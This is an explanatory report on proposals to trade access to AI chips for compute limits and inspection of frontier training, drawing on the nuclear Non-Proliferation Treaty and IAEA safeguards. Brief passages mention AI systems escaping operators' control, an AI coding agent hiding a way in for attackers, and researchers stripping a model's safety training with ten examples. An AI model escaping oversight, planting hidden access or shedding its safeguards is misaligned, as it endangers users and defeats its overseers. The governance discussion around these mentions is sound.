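# Proposals to trade access to AI chips for limits and monitoring on AI training

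## AI chips, training runs and the idea of a trade between them

Under several proposals for governing artificial intelligence, states that control the supply of advanced AI chips would let other states buy or use them if those states accepted rules on the largest AI training runs and outside checks on compliance. States that refused would not get the chips. The suppliers would commit to the same rules. The arrangement is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states accept inspection and may in return obtain peaceful nuclear technology.

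These proposals are meant to prevent harms that are rare and very large. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) warns of people using a future AI system to make a biological weapon, and of systems that pursue goals on their own and escape their operators' control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects such a loss of control to end in human extinction unless governments halt the development of AI much smarter than people.

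### Chips, compute and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centers. Nvidia's H100 is no longer the newest, but it remains the usual standard for comparison. An inspector could tell an AI chip from a phone's processor by its specialized circuits for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, and by its large amount of very fast memory.

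People measure compute, or computing power, by counting either chips or the operations they perform. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one such operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses, regardless of how fast the chips perform them. A stock of different chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same performance. For example, 10,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 20,000 H100-equivalents.

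In a training run, software adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until the model does well on its training data. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Companies use the same chips for both, so a warehouse full of AI chips may be running a chatbot or training its successor.

Frontier training runs are the largest of their time and may produce capabilities that nobody has seen before. The computation they use has grown quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. In September 2024 he placed the frontier at about 10²⁶ FLOP and thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030.

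### Why a limit in FLOP stands in for a limit on risk

A government worried about dangerous models would rather regulate what a model can do than how much compute was used to train it. But developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it, by which time someone may have stolen or misused it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a limit on capabilities but settle for one on compute because nobody can confidently predict what an untrained system will be able to do. A developer can estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, and larger runs have on the whole produced more capable models. A compute threshold also exempts nearly everyone, since by Belfield's account only a few companies can afford a frontier run, and each attempts one perhaps once or twice a year.

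The substitute is imperfect, mainly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take roughly 10²⁵ in two years. Developers have also learned to get better answers by using more compute at inference, as OpenAI did with its o-series models, and a count of training operations doesn't include that compute.

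Because of these changes, a threshold must rise or fall over time, depending on its purpose. Belfield wants to monitor the few largest runs, so he expects the threshold to rise as frontier runs grow. Preventing a particular capability requires lowering the threshold every year or slowing algorithmic progress, which is why Scher and colleagues add restrictions on AI research to their limits on compute.

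Whoever sets a compute threshold must also decide what happens when a training run crosses it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked by President Trump, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a threshold above which developers would need a license. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs from 10²² FLOP upward. Their ban would have covered models that already existed when they wrote, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, which they estimate took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

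### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, in chips

The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. No real run sustains the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose that a developer gets about 40 percent of it, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each H100. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so:

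- one H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days;
- a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 H100s for those 100 days.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, the chips for this run would cost about $900 million, excluding the building and electricity. The number of chips needed is proportional to the size of the run, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Belfield imagines for 2030 would take about 58 million, in line with his estimate of tens of millions.

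The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilization, no long interruptions and one cluster of identical chips. The first two assumptions matter most. Scher and colleagues base their timings on 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, and on 50 percent utilization. Under those assumptions, each chip does about two and a half times as much work, so 12,000 H100s would be enough for the same run. An inspector who assumed the slower rate would be less cautious, because they would overestimate how many chips a hidden project needs.

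The difference also affects how quickly the smallest clusters regulated by their agreement, those just above 16 H100-equivalents, could reach its training limits. At their rate, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At the slower rate, the same chips need 18 days and about five years. At either rate, a hobbyist with an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the level at which monitoring starts within weeks, but would need years to reach the banned level.

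### Who holds the supply

Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, Scher and colleagues reported in November 2025, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with a market share of around 90 percent, makes almost all the most advanced main processors inside AI chips. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC production process, which probably only two or three plants support. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The fast memory stacked beside the processor, called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

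The companies are also based in a small group of friendly countries. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

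Controls on AI chips would affect only a small part of the electronics industry. Belfield and co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. These chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new ones. Whoever controls the supply can therefore withhold the next generation from a state that already owns plenty of the last one.

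### Who may have chips, and what they may do with them

Governments already use that position through export controls, laws that forbid selling listed goods abroad without a license. For chips, the government defines the listed goods largely by their performance. An exporter applies for a license, naming the buyer and the intended use, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules often set a presumption of approval for some destinations and of denial for others. After the sale, the exporting government has to rely on inspections of the buyer and on prosecutions to stop diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer, place or use that the license forbids.

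The United States placed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to limit China's access to them. Belfield describes the controls as largely unilateral at first, with US allies joining later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the system as already working by "a logic of conditional access". In the first years, though, access depended mostly on who the buyer was and where they were.

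Governments can regulate how people use chips without restricting chip sales. For example, a law could require companies to notify the government before a frontier training run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a much broader rule, a cap on the compute anyone may use to train an AI. In that scenario, China and the members of NATO sign on to the cap and press other states to do the same.

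Chip sales controls and training limits each leave a gap that the other could help fill. A control on sales does not by itself stop a company from renting H100s in a foreign data center over the internet. A limit on training binds only the states that have signed it, so other states can train whatever their chips allow. The proposals join the two by letting a state have chips if it accepts rules on their use and lets others check compliance. Belfield would apply the same condition within a country, where a company could assemble a very large cluster only if it submitted its frontier training runs to oversight. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between members would normally be allowed and tracked, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Non-members could still rent computing time in member states unless the members decided otherwise, but only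 on chips whose use inspectors monitor.

Four proposals describe such a trade in some detail, but they differ in how much it depends on chips. Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify that a state regulates AI properly. The main incentive would be access to markets for products made with AI, though members could also choose to ban chip exports to uncertified states. Control of the hardware is more central to the other three proposals.

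| Proposal | Date | What a state accepts | What it receives | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization, Trager and colleagues | August 2023 | Licenses for frontier models, AI firms and large data centers; an international audit of how well the state enforces them | Certification, which opens members' markets to its AI products; help with regulation; access to safe AI technology | Sales to members of goods whose supply chains involve AI; also chips and other inputs, if members adopt export controls |
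| Chips for Peace, O'Keefe | July 2024 | Safety standards for frontier AI in its own law; monitoring of large computing providers; joint controls on non-members; contributions to shared benefits from the states that gain most | Access to frontier AI hardware and software; for states that would otherwise gain little, benefits such as subsidized AI services, computing capacity, training or cash | AI chips, and possibly large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models |
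| Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield | September 2024 | The safeguards of a new International AI Agency on frontier runs; monitoring by the agency; tracking of its advanced chips | Permission to import the most advanced AI chips in large quantities; a share in the agency's research and benefits | Large imports of those chips, until it complies |
| Halt on the development of superintelligence, Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | No training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP; limits on AI research; all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared and monitored facilities | Tracked purchases of AI chips, with approval as the norm; continued use of existing AI models | AI chips and the equipment to make them; it may also face sanctions and, if it works toward superintelligence, action to disrupt that work |

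## The nuclear bargain: peaceful technology in return for inspection

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. The Soviet Union and Britain had by then tested their own nuclear weapons, and the United States could not expect to keep the science to itself. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but little came of the shared stock of material because suppliers preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly to countries they chose. The IAEA's statute gives it what Belfield calls a dual mandate: to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose.

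The IAEA's early inspectors saw only what a state or its supplier placed under inspection, so a country could open one reactor to them and run another that nobody checked. The NPT closed that gap for the states that renounced nuclear weapons under it. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the IAEA's notice to its members, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970).

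### What the members promised

The full text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), has only eleven articles. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. These are the provisions that matter most for a trade of technology against inspection:

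| Article | Who has the duty or right | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no non-nuclear-weapon state to get them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Do not receive or make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them |
| III.1 | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
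| III.2 | All members | Supply no nuclear material, and no equipment specially made to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material |
| IV | All members | Enjoy an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
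| X | All members | May leave on three months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events that made it necessary |

The AI proposals copy Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article places a duty on the seller and covers sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including one that never joined the treaty. It can therefore work without universal membership, as long as the states that make the goods have signed. Belfield uses it as the model for his Secure Chips Agreement.

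The treaty specifies inspection much more exactly than the technology offered in return. A state that joins must open talks with the IAEA by the day it deposits its ratification, and the resulting safeguards agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. Article IV, which covers peaceful nuclear technology, sets no comparable deadline, quantity or price, and doesn't oblige any particular supplier to sell any particular reactor. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Article III.1 requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, whereas the AI proposals would have chip suppliers accept the same rules as their customers.

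North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, fell out with the IAEA in the early 1990s over how much plutonium it had produced, announced its withdrawal under Article X in 2003 and exploded its first nuclear device in 2006. It remains the only state to have left, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. A state that leaves keeps the knowledge it gained as a member, and the treaty does not oblige it to return what it bought.

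### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards start with a declaration. The state lists its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and its operators record every delivery and shipment. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and measure. For each accounting area and period they work out one figure:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

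Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 180 and has 517 left. Three kilograms are missing. Somebody may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

The IAEA judges the importance of such a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Inspectors also have a time limit, which is shorter for material that is closer to use in a weapon. They aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month.

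Measurement error limits this method. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors of such plants therefore can't rely on accounting records alone. They also seal containers, install cameras and sometimes stay on site around the clock, so that they would see material being moved even if they couldn't detect the loss by measurement.

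Accounting also does not cover material that a state never declared. Iraq, a member of the NPT, took advantage of this even though inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN and IAEA teams found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret for years. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had not seen because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them.

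The IAEA responded to this near-disaster with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. States adopt it voluntarily, but those that do must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice, often 24 hours, and swab surfaces, where a few particles can reveal past enrichment. In effect, the agency moved from checking whether a state's declaration was correct to checking whether it was complete.

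CSIS states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. That is a strong record, but Iraq's program came to light through a war rather than through inspections.

### The suppliers' rule, and India's exemption

India never joined the NPT. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States the heavy water, on India's promise of peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common conditions for nuclear sales. The United States and Canada also threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not yet ratified the treaty.

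Those threats are probably the closest historical parallel to withholding chips from non-members. Japan, a large buyer of American nuclear fuel, ratified in 1976, but even in this case the threats weren't its only new reason to do so. At about the same time, after India's test, Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, stopped telling Tokyo privately that Washington didn't want Japan to ratify.

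Article III.2 still let a buyer outside the treaty accept inspectors at the reactor it imported and keep them out of its other plants. In 1992 the suppliers closed this gap by agreeing to make major nuclear exports only to states that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the nuclear-weapon states. The rule is a political commitment that is not legally binding, and the group decides by consensus.

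The suppliers waived this requirement for India in September 2008. The United States wanted a closer partnership with a large democracy on China's border and pressed the other suppliers to agree. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and remaining reactors outside inspection. China then went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which, like India, was outside the treaty, arguing that an earlier deal covered them.

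This was less unusual than it looks. The political scientist Fuhrmann analyzed data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers gave help to strengthen allies, to build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. Each time a government considers a sale, it has to weigh these motives against a rule that makes access depend on safeguards.

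### Did the technology buy restraint?

The same agreements provide evidence that the reward could backfire. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found in a statistical analysis that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely than others to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He reports that this held even for help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. His proposed explanation, which he developed in his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, is that assistance leaves behind a nuclear bureaucracy and trained people, so a leader who later considers building a bomb finds much of the work already done.

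There are two reasons not to judge the NPT by this finding. First, a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, which may explain part of the link. Second, many of the agreements predate the treaty, when a buyer could receive a reactor without opening the rest of its program to inspection. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, the cases in Fuhrmann's later book *Atomic Assistance* include French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq between 1975 and 1981, and American help to Iran between 1957 and 1979. Iraq was a treaty member throughout its purchases, but some of the help to Iran came before the treaty existed.

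*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, comes closer to testing the bargain itself. They studied the IAEA's technical cooperation program, which gives member states training, equipment and advice in exchange for a promise of peaceful use. In data going back to 1972, states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This association appeared even though the assistance came with the promise and the agency's involvement. It could still arise because states that already wanted nuclear weapons were more likely to seek the assistance.

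Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, takes the opposite view in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He compared states with and without nuclear energy programs and did not find that those with programs were significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that an energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build. But he argues that it also draws foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons program harder to hide, and gives the state more to lose from sanctions, which could cut off its fuel and reactor parts.

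These findings may conflict less than they first appear to, because Miller looked at states that were running or building power reactors, while Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered only training or research. Sending physicists abroad gives a state skills without making it dependent on anyone, but if it gets a tenth of its electricity from imported fuel, the supplier can hurt it by stopping deliveries. If this reading is right, assistance restrains a state mainly when the state needs the supply to continue.

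### Membership, threats and protection

It is hard to tell whether the treaty as a whole slowed the spread of weapons. Of thirteen statistical studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that simply comparing members with non-members is nearly useless because states choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and signed because they gave up nothing by doing so. Others wanted one, signed under pressure, and were then constrained by the treaty. Both kinds appear in the data as members without weapons, and the second kind has a strong incentive to pass as the first.

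Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 using a method called matching. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances, then paired observations with similar estimates in which one state had joined and the other hadn't. In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, about one sixth as high. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result.

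Even if membership caused the whole difference, the estimate doesn't show how much of it came from access to nuclear technology. Members also accept inspections, make a public promise that is embarrassing to break, gain assurance that their neighbors are being inspected too, and risk punishment if they cheat.

The evidence on punishment is better. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions have mostly failed to stop weapons programs already under way, but have deterred states from starting new ones since the late 1970s, when the US Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. Looking only at cases in which a government imposed sanctions misses this effect, because it leaves out the states that the threat deterred. Reviewers of Miller's later book, in a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, mostly agree that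 he shows where to look for the effect.

Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of Miller's research. States that depended more on the United States were also more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan, both under serious military threat, gave up programs they had already begun. Washington threatened both its alliance with South Korea and the financing of a power reactor there. The nuclear reward was therefore part of the threat, but a much smaller part than the loss of American defense against North Korea.

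A government may set aside sanctions when they conflict with a larger interest. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over that country's enrichment program, then waived the sanctions two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

A threat also has to come with an assurance. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, points out that a government must believe it can avoid sanctions by holding back. If it expects sanctions to be imposed or kept in place whatever it does, they give it no reason not to build the weapon. Likewise, the threat of a cut-off of AI chips would give a state a reason to comply only if it expected to receive the chips when it did.

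Inspection also did not reliably protect states from attack. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann examined military strikes on nuclear facilities. Many of the programs attacked were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in 1981. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting.

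Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman go further in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), using a game-theoretic model and the treaty's history to argue that the regime rests on an understanding between the superpowers. In their account, each superpower wanted fewer states to be able to defy it. Each would restrain its own allies and clients if the other did the same, and together they could use threats or rewards to influence the rest. The model shows that this explanation is coherent, and the historical record fits it, but much of that record also fits other explanations.

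If they are right, calling the NPT a trade of reactors for inspection describes the terms offered to weaker states but does not explain why the offer held. The United States and the Soviet Union were both large nuclear suppliers, and a state that one refused might otherwise have turned to the other.

The evidence suggests that the reward played a fairly modest role. Technology gave states a reason to join and, where they came to depend on it, something to lose. I know of no study that isolates access to civilian technology and finds that it reduced proliferation, and two studies find that assistance was associated with more weapons programs. Studies have found stronger results for membership as a whole and for the fear of losing American support.

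### Where chips differ from enriched uranium

Belfield compares AI training to uranium enrichment, since both need a scarce input and a large plant that outsiders can detect. The comparison works better if chips stand for the centrifuges that enrich uranium than for the uranium itself. Inspectors can detect diverted nuclear material by counting what remains, but counting declared chips won't reveal a forbidden training run, because the chips are still in their racks afterward. Inspectors also need to know what the chips have been used for, just as they need to know whether centrifuges have made reactor fuel or bomb material.

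A significant quantity of chips is also hard to define. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long the owner waits, but fewer chips can complete the same training run if they run for longer. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days or 2,900 for 1,000 days. The dangerous quantity also falls over time, to about a ninth in two years on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, which is much faster than the IAEA has ever had to revise its figures.

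Obsolescence also helps the supplier because a stockpile of chips soon goes out of date, which leaves the buyer even more dependent on continued supply than it would be with imported reactor fuel. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that leaves the NPT with a stockpile of it still has usable material. But old chips fall behind only relative to newer ones. As algorithms improve, the same chips can train more capable models than they could when they were new, so a cut-off is better at keeping a state from leading than at keeping it below a fixed level of danger.

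Civilian demand for AI chips is far wider than for enriched uranium, which goes mostly to power companies, because chip users can be anywhere and in any industry. The hardware is more concentrated than its users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), who found AI-capable processors in the public cloud regions of only 30 countries, about as many as operate nuclear power plants. It also cites an estimate that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. A country can burn gas instead of building reactors, but AI chips have no close substitute. Access to chips is therefore a more valuable reward than a reactor, and refusing it does more harm to the buyer and means more lost revenue for the seller.

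Unlike nuclear material, a trained model is a file. Once a developer publishes its parameters, anyone can copy it, and no supplier can cut off the copies. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them, and free software runs the smaller ones on ordinary computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also reports an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Safeguards on chips can therefore limit who trains a large model, but they do little to control it after its release.

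Article II of the NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbors with nuclear explosions, but a device for digging could also destroy a city. Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states were therefore to provide the peaceful explosions for the others. India, outside the treaty, called its 1974 test peaceful. A training threshold takes the same approach by regulating every run above a certain size, whether the developer wants a medical assistant or a weapon. But everyone could recognize a nuclear explosion, and no comparable event separates an acceptable model from a dangerous one. The proposed thresholds already differ by a factor of a hundred.

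### The case against the nuclear model, and Belfield's replies

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two scholars of military technology, reject the nuclear framework altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to nuclear weapons. They argue that the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of a single grand treaty and distracts from practical rules for each sector that uses AI.

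This is a good argument against an NPT for AI in general. A hospital's diagnostic software and an army's targeting system need different rules, which can't be derived from a count of FLOP. The argument is weaker against safeguards confined to a handful of frontier training runs, where the concern is a capability that could cause harm in any sector. But the same chips serve all those sectors, so cutting off a state's access over a dispute about one training run would also harm people who had nothing to do with the violation, and this harm would grow as AI is used more broadly.

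Belfield, writing a year earlier, answered three objections to an "IAEA for AI", including that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replied that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of successive models would provide evidence of how serious the danger is. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because evidence of a danger doesn't by itself make states willing to accept inspectors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* attributes states' acceptance of IAEA inspection to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

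Another objection was that AI is intangible software, while inspectors can weigh uranium. Belfield answers that only the finished model is intangible. Training it takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity, perhaps five gigawatts for a frontier run in 2030, so he argues that inspectors should focus on the training run, much as nuclear inspectors focus on enrichment. He is right about the largest runs, but his argument weakens as the compute needed for a given capability falls. He acknowledges that large algorithmic gains or advances in training across scattered sites would make his proposals much less compelling.

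Some critics also called the IAEA a failure. Belfield counters that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. The record since 1970 mostly supports his view, though the agency's failure to detect Iraq's violations is a large exception. A greater problem for anyone who wants to copy the agency is how slowly it developed. It began work in 1957, agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, and gained broader powers to look for undeclared activities in 1997. Over those forty years, a significant quantity of plutonium was still measured in kilograms.

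## Chips for Peace: safety rules, shared benefits and export controls in one package

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked on policy at OpenAI before joining the Institute for Law & AI, published *Chips for Peace* in July 2024. It proposes a coalition of states that would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and deny chips, cloud computing and dangerous models to non-members. It puts more weight on sharing benefits than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. The United States and its democratic allies would start the coalition because they dominate the chip supply chain, and most states willing to accept the whole package could join.

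### The three commitments

Each member would pass its own law requiring frontier systems developed or deployed on its territory to meet common safety standards. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, so each member could decide for itself how to handle issues such as copyright or biased hiring software.

O'Keefe proposes no cap on training compute. Regulators would watch the companies that use the most computing power from large providers, since those are the likely frontier developers. Evaluators would test new models for specific dangerous capabilities before release, and models without them would fall outside the agreement. Common rules would determine whether and how developers could release the others, and he expects technical safeguards and ordinary policing to be enough in many cases. A company could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which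 Scher and colleagues would ban training, if the model proved harmless.

This approach leaves most developers alone, but evaluators can judge a model only once it exists, so Scher and colleagues settle for a compute limit. Nobody has written the standards yet, either. Developers train models partly by having people judge whether the output is acceptable, which gets harder as the output gets more complicated. In the podcast interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe gives the example of an AI agent that writes thousands of lines of code for a whole application. A reviewer would struggle to be sure that the agent hadn't hidden a way in for an attacker.

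The commitment to share benefits would require the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI to contribute to programs for other members, especially those in the Global South. O'Keefe suggests subsidized access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running the models, training and cash. Recipients would choose what suits them, and he wants them to lead the drafting of these commitments.

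Members would also cooperate to stop non-members from developing, stealing, buying or using high-risk models, except on terms the members set jointly. They would require developers to guard model weights (the model's parameters) against theft. They would coordinate export controls, starting with chips and chipmaking equipment and perhaps later adding large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of models known to be dangerous. O'Keefe thinks the group could at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Any COCOM member could block another's request to sell a listed good, whereas members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each decide for themselves which sales to allow.

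Governments have little experience controlling exports of anything as easy to copy as an AI model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies the closest precedent as the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 decision to control exports of "intrusion software", which is used to break into computers. Shared controls on physical chips also depend on every major supplier continuing to take part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a common list of countries that would need a license from an international authority to buy chips, and concludes that this arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

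### How the commitments support one another, and where they conflict

If members only regulated AI at home, a developer could move to a country with laxer rules. Export controls make that move less attractive because the lax country can't get the chips. If members added export controls but shared nothing, other states would bear the burden of rules for an industry they don't own, while China offered them technology on easier terms. O'Keefe told Frazier and colleagues that it would be unrealistic, and perhaps immoral, to expect other countries to cooperate without an incentive. If members shared chips and models without safety rules, they would spread the danger they meant to limit.

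The commitments also conflict, because every chip or model that members share is another they must keep from being misused. O'Keefe warns that a state could join, collect computing hardware and model weights, then leave and keep them. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but do little damage if it defects, and he says the agreement may depend on finding such benefits.

Chips for Peace also depends on the value of what members can withhold. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US controls on chips and hardware alone won't prevent China from developing more advanced AI. If Chinese companies could export large numbers of comparable chips, a state could leave the agreement and buy from them.

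### Common standards, national laws

O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international regulator supervise their AI companies directly. Instead, members would negotiate common standards through a central organization and write them into national law. He models this on the IAEA's safety standards and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF publishes recommendations that countries turn into laws for their banks. Assessors from other countries then visit to review the laws and how well they work in practice, and publish their findings. FATF can't fine anyone, but it publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks then tend to treat customers from those countries as riskier, which makes their payments slower and more expensive.

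Under Chips for Peace, experts from the central organization would inspect or evaluate members, and members would review one another. The most powerful members would keep using their intelligence services, prosecutors and diplomats to find and correct lapses. A state that didn't comply would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

Peer review probably suits AI less well than banking. Many countries have experienced bank supervisors, but few have people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and many of those people have worked for the companies under review. Expulsion is so severe that members would hesitate to use it for anything short of a flagrant violation, and O'Keefe describes no formal penalty between a bad report and expulsion. He also gives no voting rule for expelling a member, though he wants procedures to restrain the strongest members from acting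 alone on export controls.

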